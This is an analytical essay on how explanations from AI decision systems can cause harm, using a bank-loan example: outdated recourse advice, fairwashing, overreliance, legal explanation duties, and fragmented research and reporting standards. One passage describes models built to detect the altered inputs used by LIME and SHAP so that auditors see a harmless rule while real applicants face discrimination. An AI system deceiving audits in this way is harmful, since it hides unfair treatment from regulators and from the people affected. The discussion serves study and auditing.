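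A researcher who counted reversed decisions would record this as a success. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) argues that advice should aim to change the underlying outcome as well as the model's prediction. To give such advice, the bank would need to know which features cause repayment, and it can't learn this from a model trained only to predict defaults. Advice that changes only the score also tends to lose its effect. Once many applicants have registered telephones, a retrained model will give telephones less weight, and people who followed the old advice may no longer benefit.

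Whether the explanations harmed her depends on what she would have done without them. At the start, requesting an average-sized loan would have lowered her score to 0.48, and the smaller repayments would have been easier to afford. If she would have thought of requesting that loan herself, she lost more than a year by following the advice about income. If she would have given up, she may have lost little, and she did end up with a higher salary.

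The evidence on failed recourse consists mostly of arguments and simulations. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) found that changes in the data and the model can invalidate the steps that recourse software recommends. It does not show how many borrowers have lost time or money by following outdated advice. To find out, a lender would have to track refused applicants for several years, including those who never reapplied.

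### Explanations that hide unfairness

Regulators, auditors and journalists may also rely on explanations to judge whether a bank treats people fairly. An explanation can mislead them even if nobody meant it to. Suppose the bank's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 15 points. An auditor replaces it with a simple formula that imitates it, and the formula approves 56% of men and 53% of women. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a general relationship that applies here:

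gap in the explanation = gap in the model + (average error for men − average error for women)

The formula is 4 points too low for men and 8 points too high for women, so it shows a gap of 3 points instead of 15. With equal numbers of men and women, it could still agree with the model in 94% of cases. The auditor would miss most of the inequality even though the explanation is faithful by the usual standard.

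If the bank chose that formula *because* it looked fair, this would be fairwashing. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the term in a 2019 paper, *Fairwashing*, which showed that an organisation can search many simple sets of rules for one that closely imitates its model but appears fairer. Fairwashing is an intended harm, so it is closer to a dark pattern than to a pitfall, although the auditor would see the same formula whether or not the bank meant to mislead.

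A company can also build a model that misleads explanation software that nobody has tampered with. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detect the unrealistic altered copies on which LIME and SHAP rely. These models apply a harmless rule to the copies while still discriminating against real people, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, see such demonstrations as examples of a general limit. They argue that nobody can establish the fairness of an explanation from observed data without assumptions about cause and effect. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by counting how many men and women the bank approves, which doesn't require an explanation.

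Fairwashing of this kind has so far been shown only in the laboratory, but something similar has happened in a system that millions of people use. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) placed ads on Facebook and compared the targeting they had chosen with the reasons Facebook gave users for seeing the ads. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They showed at most one of the attributes an advertiser had chosen, usually the one that applied to the most people. An advertiser who targeted a sensitive trait could therefore hide it by adding a common one. The study doesn't show that Facebook intended this flaw or that advertisers exploited it.

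### Legal duties met only in form

An organisation can also comply with a duty to explain by sending people text they can't use. The refused applicant might receive a letter saying that an automated system considered her income, her credit history and other relevant factors. She wouldn't learn from it what had gone wrong or whether she had grounds to complain. If she took the letter as proof that someone had checked the decision, she might not contest a mistake. The bank's managers might cite the same letters as evidence that staff oversee the model, even if loan officers regard the decisions as the system's.

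At least one dispute over an inadequate explanation has been documented. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and an Austrian court found that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had not told her enough about how the check worked. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. That is in effect a counterfactual explanation, and it could meet the Court's standard and still fail her in any of the three ways described above.

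Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a further right when an organisation bases a decision that affects them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

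It is less clear when people can use this right. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For uses such as credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may already be in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so a refused applicant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

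Article 86 also leaves courts to decide whether a person must be able to act on the explanation, how long any advice should stay valid, and whether explanations must be equally accurate for different groups. A bank could send every refused applicant a few clear sentences from a language model and appear to comply. If those sentences were wrong for most women, as GPT-4o-mini's were in the Saudi data, the bank might never find out unless somebody compared them with the model's actual reasons.

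## Why the findings remain scattered

A bank that wanted to check its explanations for all these harms would have to look through studies from several fields. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that this division makes the harms harder to understand. Machine learning researchers have mostly studied technical faults, such as unstable or unfaithful explanations. Researchers in other fields, including the social sciences, have studied how explanations clash with people's needs, beliefs and ways of reasoning. Most studies treat the problem they examine as independent of the others, so they can miss failures that combine.

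Suppose a bank refuses two applicants whose incomes differ by £500, and its software gives a different main reason for each refusal. The cause may be LIME's random sampling or a sharp change in the model's own behaviour. A bank officer expects similar reasons for applicants who look alike to her, so she may decide the system is unfair and ignore it. A developer who knows only the research on instability would try to make LIME's output more stable, but this would make the explanations less faithful if the model's behaviour really does change sharply.

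According to Bove and colleagues, such partial views have led some researchers to propose training models so that LIME and SHAP disagree less. This odd approach changes the system that makes the decisions to suit the tools meant to describe it.

The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on a reading of recent papers, not a measurement of how isolated the fields are. Counting how often papers on the same effect cite work from other fields would test it directly. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that, of 253 papers on explainable AI that mentioned some kind of test with people, only 11 cited a 2017 paper that urged the field to learn from the social sciences. This is indirect evidence, since researchers can draw on psychology without citing that paper.

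Several conditions, described below, may keep the findings scattered. Researchers have documented most of them, but whether they have this effect is usually conjecture.

### Different names for related effects

| Field | Terms | What might happen at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Automation bias, illusion of explanatory depth | An officer accepts bad advice, or thinks she understands the model when she doesn't |
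| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, explainability pitfall, cognitive load | An officer accepts bad advice, or gets lost in a long explanation |
| Machine learning | Unfaithfulness, instability, disagreement | The screen gives a reason the model did not use |
| Security and privacy | Membership inference, model extraction, linkage | An outsider copies the model or learns a customer's income |
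| Fairness | Fidelity gap, fairwashing | Explanations are worse for one group, or hide discrimination |

Some of these terms describe different things, but others overlap almost completely. When an officer accepts a bad recommendation, a psychologist would call it automation bias and an interface researcher would call it overreliance. Attempts to connect the fields have added more terms. Ehsan and Riedl introduced "pitfalls" in 2021 because they found few concepts for harm that nobody intended. Martens and colleagues call the harms of explanations "caveats", and Bove and colleagues use the term "failures".

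A review's search terms can affect what it finds. Anik and Bunt searched for phrases such as "explainability pitfalls" and "harms of AI explanations", and also followed citations. The problems they list include overreliance, misreading, mental effort and poor interface design, but not the exposure of training data. Yet *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, another review, found 57 articles from 2019 to 2024 on the conflict between privacy and explanation. Researchers writing about membership inference have little reason to use the word "pitfall". The gap may also exist because Ehsan and Riedl's definition of a pitfall concerns users, and the people in the training data often aren't users.

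Even a search with broad terms can miss many papers. In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 20 leading journals and conferences for experiments on explanations and kept 74 papers. They found another 33, nearly a third of their final set, by following citations. Some of those 33 probably appeared outside the original 20 venues, so different vocabulary can't account for all of them. Differences in naming are well documented, but how many findings reviewers miss because of them is unknown.

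### Harm as a by-product

Researchers often discover a harm while studying something else. Ehsan and Riedl write that the robot experiment behind the idea of pitfalls showed unintended effects "amongst other things". It was mainly about how a person's background affects their view of explanations, so someone looking for evidence of harm would not expect to find it under the title *The Who in XAI*.

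Incidental findings are also less reliable. If researchers compare two groups on ten unrelated outcomes and explanations affect none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Other researchers may reasonably wait to cite such a result until someone tests it in a planned experiment, which may never happen. For example, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations made people follow more of GPT-4o's mistakes, but they had not planned that analysis.

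These examples show that incidental findings occur, but they don't show that such findings are a major reason the evidence is scattered. Findings can also be distorted when later papers cite them. One paper cited the hospital trial for a drop in accuracy but left out the comparison that mattered.

### Tests that would not detect harm

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that earlier experiments had concentrated on whether people could interpret explanations, trusted them and liked using them, and that fewer had examined decisions. A bank, for example, might find that 90% of its officers consider a new explanation screen clear, and that its explanations agree with the model in 95% of cases. The bank could not tell from either figure whether officers accept more bad recommendations.

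Some tests are even weaker. Suh and colleagues found that many papers asked people little more than whether an output was explainable, or whether they preferred it to a baseline with obvious faults such as grammatical errors. An explanation could pass both tests and still mislead its users.

Technical scores and questionnaires are poor substitutes for watching what people do. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and reports that technical measures of an explanation's quality typically disagree with results from people who use it. Saliency maps have often increased trust without improving decisions. In some studies comparing two explanation methods, users performed worse with the one they rated higher.

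The failure to measure bad decisions has good support as a cause, because an experiment that never counts them cannot show an increase. This cause may matter less now than in 2020. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 13 measured overreliance directly, although the two reviewers had selected studies that used objective measures.

### How rare are studies with people?

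Suh and colleagues' title makes the field look almost untested. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 mentioned tests with people in their titles or abstracts. They read these, removed 16 that were off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation method on people.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure is probably much too low. The second search looked for words such as "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". An abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have qualified, because the list did not include "study", and an abstract that said only "we recruited 200 participants" would not have qualified either. Suh and colleagues did not read the roughly 18,000 papers that this search excluded.

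Two other reviews also suggest that 128 is an undercount. Müller found 52 publications that measured how saliency maps affect people's performance on image tasks, and Reinhard and colleagues found 107 papers with experiments on explanations. If only 128 papers had tested explanations on people, these two reviews would cover most of them, even though both left out large parts of the field.

Suh and colleagues cite three earlier counts:

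| Papers counted | Number | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop on explainable AI, 2017 | 23 | 0% |
| Explainable reinforcement learning | 25 | 32% |
| Leading AI conferences | 300 | about 20% |
| Suh and colleagues' database search | 18,254 | 0.7% |

Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine in ten of the relevant papers, the share would be only 7%. The search would have to have missed even more to match the 20% at leading conferences. But the two samples differ, because the database search also picked up papers by scientists who used explanation methods to study, say, a chemical process, and who had no reason to test them on the public. The true share is probably well above 0.7% but still a minority. Reading a random sample of 300 excluded papers would give a much better estimate.

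The share of studies that test explanations also depends on what counts as a test. According to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, a trade magazine's summary of a 2026 review, about half of the publications on explanations in cancer imaging included validation. Validation can be purely technical, so this figure is consistent with a low share of tests on people.

The quality of the studies with people varies too. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. The count of 128 also doesn't show how many studies compared AI advice with and without an explanation.

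### One behaviour, several labels

Researchers who do measure reliance don't always mean the same thing by it. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in their 22 studies. The traditional view, used in ten, compares the advice with the final decision. The appropriateness view, used in another ten, also considers the person's first judgement and counts only cases where either that judgement or the advice was right, but not both. The dominance view, used in two, asks whether the technology's influence helped or hurt. The same behaviour can therefore get quite different labels:

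| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The choice of measure also changes how large an effect appears. Suppose a loan officer handles 20 applications on which the AI is wrong. Her first judgement is wrong on eight of them and right on 12. After seeing the advice, she keeps her eight wrong answers and abandons three of her right ones. The traditional measure gives an overreliance rate of 11 in 20, or 55%. The appropriateness measure counts only the correct judgements she abandoned, which gives 3 in 12, or 25%. If explanations led her to abandon six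 right answers instead of three, the traditional rate would rise by about a quarter, to 70%, while the appropriateness rate would double to 50%.

Two research groups could describe the same harm differently, one as modest and the other as severe, because their published percentages measure different things. Anyone combining their results would need the underlying counts. This makes inconsistent measurement one of the better-supported causes of scattering, though it matters only if researchers don't publish their data.

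### Incentives and unpublished results

Researchers who invent an explanation method have a reason to hope it works. They might not publish an experiment in which it fails, or they might report that users liked the method but omit that users made more mistakes with it. It is reasonable to suspect such selective reporting, but there is no direct evidence that it has distorted the research on explanations. Haag tested a set of 33 studies for withheld results and found no sign of any, but such tests can easily miss a problem in a set that small.

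Wider research on people working with AI offers some evidence that disappointing results go unpublished. If all experiments are published, the small ones should vary more than the large ones but have roughly the same average result. If disappointing small experiments stay unpublished, the remaining small ones will look too favourable. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found this kind of imbalance when comparing people with AI to people alone, but not when comparing them to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The paper suggests that many researchers and journals assume readers care mainly about whether AI improves on unaided people.

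In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 newer papers on generative AI. Smaller experiments again reported larger gains over people working alone (p < 0.001). However, a method for estimating the number of missing studies found none, and small experiments may differ in other ways, such as using tasks that suit the AI better. The team included only peer-reviewed work, so they could not compare published results with unpublished ones.

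If this bias exists, it affects the comparison with unaided people, which already makes explanations look better than they are. Neither analysis tested for bias in the effect of explanations alone.

Negative results are published. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven studies reported that the conditions they tested improved people's reliance, five reported that they made it worse, and six reported no clear effect. But the negative results include conditions such as harder tasks, which researchers would expect to make reliance worse, so reporting them doesn't count against a method that researchers favour.

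These tests also can't detect a harm that researchers measured but left out of a published paper. Comparing papers with the plans researchers registered beforehand could reveal such omissions.

### Short tasks

A typical experiment lasts less than an hour, but some harms take months to develop. A trainee may learn a false rule from explanations and apply it long afterwards, and an applicant may spend a year following advice that no longer works. Raees and Papangelis found that studies rarely examine how reliance develops over time, and Reinhard and colleagues call for research on long-term effects.

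Short experiments are also bad at finding rare harms. In Matschak and colleagues' car-pricing experiment, 102 people saw explanations and made 1,224 decisions in total. If explanations caused one additional disastrous mistake in every 1,000 decisions, we would expect about one in the whole experiment, and nobody could tell it from an ordinary error. At a bank that handles 30,000 applications a year, the same rate would mean 30 such mistakes a year.

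Artificial conditions add to the problem. Seven of the 22 experiments on reliance simulated the AI, and nearly half gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so results from crowdworkers may not carry over to professionals. Experiments are well documented to be short and artificial, but the claim that longer ones would find more harm is an inference, since people might also learn to ignore bad explanations.

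### What incident records contain

Experience from real use could fill this gap if companies reported it. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that developers have little incentive to do so without laws or reporting standards, because admitting a problem exposes them to lawsuits and bad publicity. They did not measure how much goes unreported, but a bank that found its explanations were causing bad loans, for example, would have an incentive to remove them without telling anyone.

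The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of reported AI problems, held more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more news stories, legal documents and other reports. Abercrombie and colleagues used the repository to build a classification with nine categories and 69 subcategories. It sorts incidents by the harm people suffered, not by its cause. A wrongly refused loan could appear as a financial loss whether the fault lay with the model, the loan officer or the explanation the officer was shown.

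Some entries may mention a misleading explanation in their text, and a search of the full records would show how many. But even a thorough search would probably find few cases of overreliance. To report one, a journalist would have to know that the officer saw an explanation and that it changed her decision, and the applicant usually knows neither. A single incident also can't show what the officer would have done without the explanation.

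Faults that people can see in the explanation itself are easier to document. Researchers placed their own advertisements on Facebook and found that its explanations of them were incomplete, and the Austrian credit case became public because the woman sued. A shortage of incident reports does not show either that harm is rare or that companies are hiding much of it.

### Perhaps the results really differ

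Findings may look scattered because explanations have different effects in different situations. Müller's review is the best evidence for this. Some of the studies it covers asked people to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer or spotting its errors, while others asked them to classify an image with the AI's help. When saliency maps helped people judge the AI, it was usually on cases the AI got wrong, whereas when they helped people classify images, it was usually on cases the AI got right.

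A plausible reason for this pattern is that the same explanation can help with one task and hinder another. If an AI mistakes a dog for a wolf and the map highlights the snow behind it, someone checking the AI learns that it relied on the wrong part of the image, but someone trying to identify the animal may waste time looking at the snow. Two experiments with the same map could therefore correctly report opposite effects.

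Müller also found that the results depended surprisingly little on the choice of saliency method and a great deal on what researchers compared the maps with. These patterns need confirmation. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods and grouped the results after the 68 studies were complete, and with enough ways to group results, some patterns will appear by chance.

The average effect of explanations on decisions is also less uncertain than the variety of studies suggests. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers that found no significant difference between AI advice with and without explanations. Haag's later analysis is fairly consistent with this result. It found a very small average gain, with a few unusual estimates causing most of the disagreement.

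Reviewers have collected the experiments on some individual topics, such as saliency maps, reliance, and privacy attacks. The findings are more scattered across topics. Reinhard and colleagues' review, for example, covers information systems and human-computer interaction but excludes purely technical papers. A bank that relied on it could learn about overreliance but would have to look elsewhere for the risk that explanations reveal its customers' data.

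### Telling poor reporting from real variation

Registered experiments offer one way to distinguish selective reporting from real variation in results, because researchers publish their planned measures and analyses before they see the data. If registered experiments found smaller benefits or more harm than similar unregistered ones, selective reporting would be a likely reason. If their results varied as much as those of unregistered experiments, the variation would probably be real.

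An example of such planning is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which non-experts looked for defective items. The researchers decided in advance on three reasons for excluding participants. With nobody excluded, people who received explanations scored 6.3 percentage points higher on balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on defective and sound items) than people using a black-box AI. The gain stayed between 4.8 and 7.2 points under the different combinations of exclusion rules. Careless or selective exclusion is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, so it is good evidence that explanations help with some tasks.

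Researchers could also easily test Müller's pattern by showing two groups the same images and saliency maps, then asking one group to judge the AI and the other to classify the images. If the maps helped the first group mainly with the AI's mistakes and the second mainly with its correct answers, the difference in task would explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. If both groups responded alike, poor or inconsistent reporting would become a more likely explanation.

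Simply collecting more papers would not settle the question. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in studies where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002), but those studies may also have used better AI or easier tasks. For this reason, the researchers describe such comparisons as exploratory.

Old data may already contain some of the answer. Researchers who recorded every first judgement, piece of advice and final decision can still calculate how often people followed right and wrong advice. If many experiments that reported no effect on accuracy turn out to show a rise in overreliance, then their choice of measure hid the harm. Recalculating the results would cost far less than running new experiments, but it is possible only if researchers kept the individual decisions as well as the averages.

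## What a unified account would need

At least four papers have tried to put the harms of AI explanations into a single classification. A bank could use any of them as a list of possible harms, but not to predict which harms its own explanations would cause, how often they would occur or who would suffer them.

### Four classifications and one bad loan

The oldest of the four, *Managing the tension between opposing effects of explainability of artificial intelligence* (Abedin, 2021), reviewed 39 journal articles and described five opposing effects. An explanation that developers find clear may mean nothing to a layperson (comprehensibility). The systems that perform best are often the hardest to explain (conduct). Explanations can expose trade secrets or help attackers (confidentiality). Some behaviour of a complex system may be impossible to prove or explain (completeness), and people may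 trust a system too much or too little (confidence). Abedin was already complaining that reports of unexpected outcomes were scattered and lacked detail.

A bank whose model nobody can fully explain has a completeness problem whether or not it shows anyone an explanation, so completeness is not really an effect of showing explanations.

Bove and colleagues (2024) divide failures into system-specific and user-specific ones. System-specific failures include misleading explanations, where the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, and contradictory ones, where two pieces of information conflict. User-specific failures occur when the explanation has the wrong format for the user's question, when its content contradicts what an expert knows, or when a cognitive bias distorts how the user reads it.

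Anik and Bunt (2026) reviewed earlier work and found two categories of problems. The first is effects on users, such as overreliance, misreading and frustration. The second is design faults, such as distracting interfaces, ambiguity and information that people can't act on.

Martens and colleagues separate causes from harms and list seven of each. An explanation may be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. The result may be a wrong decision, low adoption of AI, a privacy breach, a leak of trade secrets, manipulation, an unfair decision, or money wasted on unneeded explanations. Unlike Anik and Bunt, they include deliberate harm.

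To compare the four, suppose a model recommends a loan for someone who will default. The explanation accurately lists the model's reasons. The loan officer would have rejected the recommendation without the explanation, but the reasons look sensible, so she approves the loan.

| Classification | Where the bad loan belongs | Difficulty | A harm without its own class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abedin | Confidence in AI | The class also covers mistrust, the opposite error | Worse explanations for one group |
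| Bove and colleagues | Misleading explanation | The class ignores how the officer reasoned | Loss of privacy |
| Anik and Bunt | Overreliance | The effect is in one category and its cause may be in the other | Loss of privacy |
| Martens and colleagues | Wrong decision | No listed cause clearly fits | False lessons that people apply elsewhere |

The bad loan doesn't fit neatly into either half of Bove and colleagues' scheme. It requires both a wrong prediction and an officer who is too easily reassured. They discuss overreliance under cognitive bias, but that half of the scheme assumes an accurate prediction and a faithful explanation. They argue that failures often combine in this way, but leave the study of combinations to future work.

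Martens and colleagues' list of seven causes has a different gap: it covers only properties of explanations. The officer's explanation was faithful, clear and complete enough for her purpose. Calling it irrelevant because it didn't help her spot the error would make every harmful explanation irrelevant, and the label would be uninformative. In their text, Martens and colleagues blame such decisions partly on automation bias, but their list leaves it out because it is a tendency in people.

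Martens and colleagues ask researchers to measure how frequent and severe each cause and harm is, and which causes lead to which harms. Seven causes and seven harms give 49 possible links, not counting causes that act together.

### A comparison and a chain of events

A unified account has to start by comparing the outcome with the explanation to the outcome without it. In one of Martens and colleagues' imagined examples, a judge rejects a plea agreement because an explanation stresses the defendant's unstable employment and criminal record, even though the model predicts a low risk of reoffending. The explanation harmed the defendant only if the judge would have accepted the agreement after seeing the prediction alone.

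The account also needs to trace the chain of events from the model to the explanation, the reader's interpretation, her action and the consequence. In the case of the bad loan, the prediction was wrong and the officer misinterpreted the explanation, so a more faithful explanation would not have helped.

Researchers in different fields usually study different links between an explanation and the harm it causes, and their results can't simply be combined. Suppose one experiment finds that 30 out of 100 officers misread an explanation, and another finds that 30 out of 100 accept a bad recommendation. These results don't show that misreading causes the bad decisions, because neither experiment measures how many officers do both. If the two were unrelated, about 9 officers in 100 would do both (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). If 25 did both, the connection would be strong.

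A study would have to measure both the misreading and the bad decisions in the same people to tell these possibilities apart. It would also have to correct the misreading for half of the participants to show that the misreading causes the bad decisions.

### Who loses, how often and how badly

The party harmed by an explanation is often not the one who reads it. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a credit card company explains all 100 million of its daily transactions at $0.01 each, including those it never flagged as suspicious. The company spends $1 million a day, mostly on explanations that customers don't want. A classification limited to harms to users would miss this loss.

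A unified account would need more than one number to describe severity. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes a general classification of harms that also covers who the victims are, how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. These attributes matter for explanations too. A bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal, but it can't make a neighbour forget a diagnosis that an explanation revealed. It is better to report duration and reversibility separately than to combine them in a score, because there is no obvious way to weigh one permanent leak against a hundred loans that arrive a month late.

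Researchers also have to count benefits, and in the same units as harms. Suppose a bank's model makes 27,000 right recommendations and 3,000 wrong ones a year. Explanations lead officers to accept 270 more of the right ones and 180 more of the wrong ones, so they make 90 fewer mistakes in total. Assume that each right recommendation they newly accept is a sound loan that earns the bank £800, and each wrong one is a loan that defaults and costs it £5,000:

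| | Number | Bank's gain or loss on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sound loans | 270 | +£800 | +£216,000 |
| Extra loans that default | 180 | −£5,000 | −£900,000 |
| Net effect | 90 fewer mistakes | | −£684,000 |

A researcher who reported only accuracy would call these explanations a success, but the bank's accountant would want to remove them. Neither figure shows that 270 people got a loan they could repay and 180 now have a debt they can't repay.

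### Predictions that could fail

Abedin's framework relies on contingency theory, the idea from management research that the best way to organise something depends on circumstances. Abedin concludes that an explanation should fit the context in which people use it. This is hard to dispute, but it is compatible with any result. If explanations help in a hospital and do harm in a bank, the difference can be attributed to context. A useful account has to specify which conditions matter and predict the direction of their effect before anyone runs the experiment.

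Such predictions can be simple. Suppose officers accept 50% of bad recommendations without explanations and 62% with them. One account of this 12-point effect is that explanations make the model look more competent than it is. If so, telling all officers how often the model is wrong should shrink the effect. If acceptance then fell to 45% without explanations and 48% with them, the effect would be only 3 points and the account would have passed the test. If acceptance instead fell to 40% and 52%, the account would have failed, because officers would have become more cautious in general but explanations would still be adding 12 points.

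A unified account would need many predictions of this kind, including some about harms outside the evidence it was based on. None of the four classifications makes predictions specific enough to test this way. That isn't a fault in a classification, but it means that even a complete list of harms would not be a theory of them.

### A reporting record

Researchers could meet most of these requirements without agreeing on a theory if they reported their experiments in the same form. The table below shows a proposed form, filled in for Anik and Bunt's experiment on dataset documentation. A blank cell means their workshop paper doesn't give the information, and "none" means the experiment didn't include that item.

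| Field | What to report | Anik and Bunt's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and readers | What people saw and who they were | Summary or detailed documentation of training data, visible at once or opened on demand; 32 participants |
| Comparison | The same system without an explanation | None: all four versions included documentation |
| Model and explanation | How often the advice was right, and how faithful the explanation was | |
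| Interpretation | What people concluded, checked against the truth | People felt they understood more with detail; only a limited check of what they understood |
| Action | How often people followed right and wrong advice | None: no consequential decisions |
| People affected | Who gained or lost, including people who never saw the explanation | Participants made more mental effort with detail |
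| Frequency | Number of harms in each group, and the number of chances for harm | |
| Severity | Size, duration and reversibility | Average effort of 3.5 out of 7 with detail |
| Conditions | Task, stakes, time pressure and length of follow-up | Scenarios, then questionnaires and interviews |
| Benefits | Gains, in the same units as harms where possible | Higher ratings for trust, fairness, understanding and learning with detail |
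| Search for harm | Planned in advance or noticed later | Mental effort measured; possible overconfidence considered afterwards |
| Prediction | A result that would have counted against the proposed mechanism | |

The difference between a blank and "none" matters because a reader can easily mistake a missing measurement for evidence of no harm. Anik and Bunt's participants preferred the detailed documentation, and a summary of the experiment might not mention harm. The record shows that no participant made a decision that could have gone wrong.

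A good experiment can leave several rows of the table empty, so the number of rows it fills is not a score out of twelve. Anik and Bunt wanted to know how much detail to include in documentation, and a group without documentation would not have helped them answer that. The hospital trial of biased AI advice would fill in the comparison row, but its clinicians judged written cases, so their decisions could not affect any patient. Other researchers can use the empty rows to decide what to study next.

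### What medical trials report

Medicine has been working on a similar form for decades. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996. According to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, the 2001 version had only one item on harms. Reports kept covering benefits much better than harms, so a separate harms checklist followed in 2004, but it remained unclear whether authors and journals routinely used it. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) added several items from the harms checklist to the main one, which now has 30 items.

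Under the 2025 checklist, a trial report should state objectives for both benefits and harms, explain how the researchers defined and looked for harms, list all harms in each group, and weigh them against the benefits. It should also describe the comparison treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it. The proposed record includes these items and adds how the reader interpreted the explanation and how it affected people outside the experiment. A drug mostly affects the patient who takes it, so listing harms by treatment group usually works. In a study of AI explanations, such a list would miss an applicant whom an officer refused because of an explanation.

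Medical researchers also have useful terms that separate a harm from its suspected cause. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an adverse event, which is any unwanted medical occurrence in a participant, from an adverse reaction, which is an event that the treatment caused. Every bad recommendation an officer accepts is comparable to an event, but only the excess over the group without explanations is comparable to a reaction. A doctor can sometimes stop a drug and see whether a rash clears, but an officer can't forget an explanation she has read, so researchers have to rely on the comparison between groups.

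There is reasonable evidence that a checklist helps. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. They caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect. Journals that endorse a checklist may have been stricter to begin with.

A checklist doesn't guarantee that researchers report harms well, though. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* scored 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery against the 2022 version of the harms checklist. The researchers described the treatments adequately in 56 trials but fully defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms in only 14. Some of the trials may be older than that version, but a harms checklist has existed since 2004.

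Researchers can also change what they report after seeing the data. The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, cites a study that checked 102 trial reports against their original plans and found that 62% had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome, as had 40% in a further 48 trials. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes. People who study explanations should therefore register their comparison, their planned search for harm and their prediction in advance.

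### Audits and a shared registry

Anik and Bunt want organisations to look for pitfalls too. They propose audits that examine how explanations work under difficult conditions, such as high stakes or time pressure, and periodic reviews like those many organisations already carry out for privacy and accessibility. Teams would then record what they learned in a shared registry so others could avoid the same mistakes.

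An audit is the more practical of these ideas, because a bank can run one alone and benefits directly from the result. It could add invented applications with recommendations known to be wrong to its officers' work, which would put no real applicant at risk, and show explanations with a random half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of these recommendations from 50% to 60%, the bank would need about 385 decisions in each half. It would need more if a few officers made most of the decisions, since one officer's decisions tend to be similar. Only discussing what might go wrong would take less time, but the bank would learn much less about overreliance.

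The registry has a harder problem, which is that Anik and Bunt don't say who would report to it or why. The people who know most about a harm often have the least reason to report it:

| Who could report | Reason to report | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A journal or funder requires it | Extra work, or poor results for their own method |
| Software developers | A regulator requires it | Lawsuits and lost sales |
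| Banks | They learn from other banks' reports | Competitors learn from theirs |
| Loan officers | They want a better tool | They may have to admit a mistake, or never notice it |
| Refused applicants | They want a new decision | They don't know what the officer saw |

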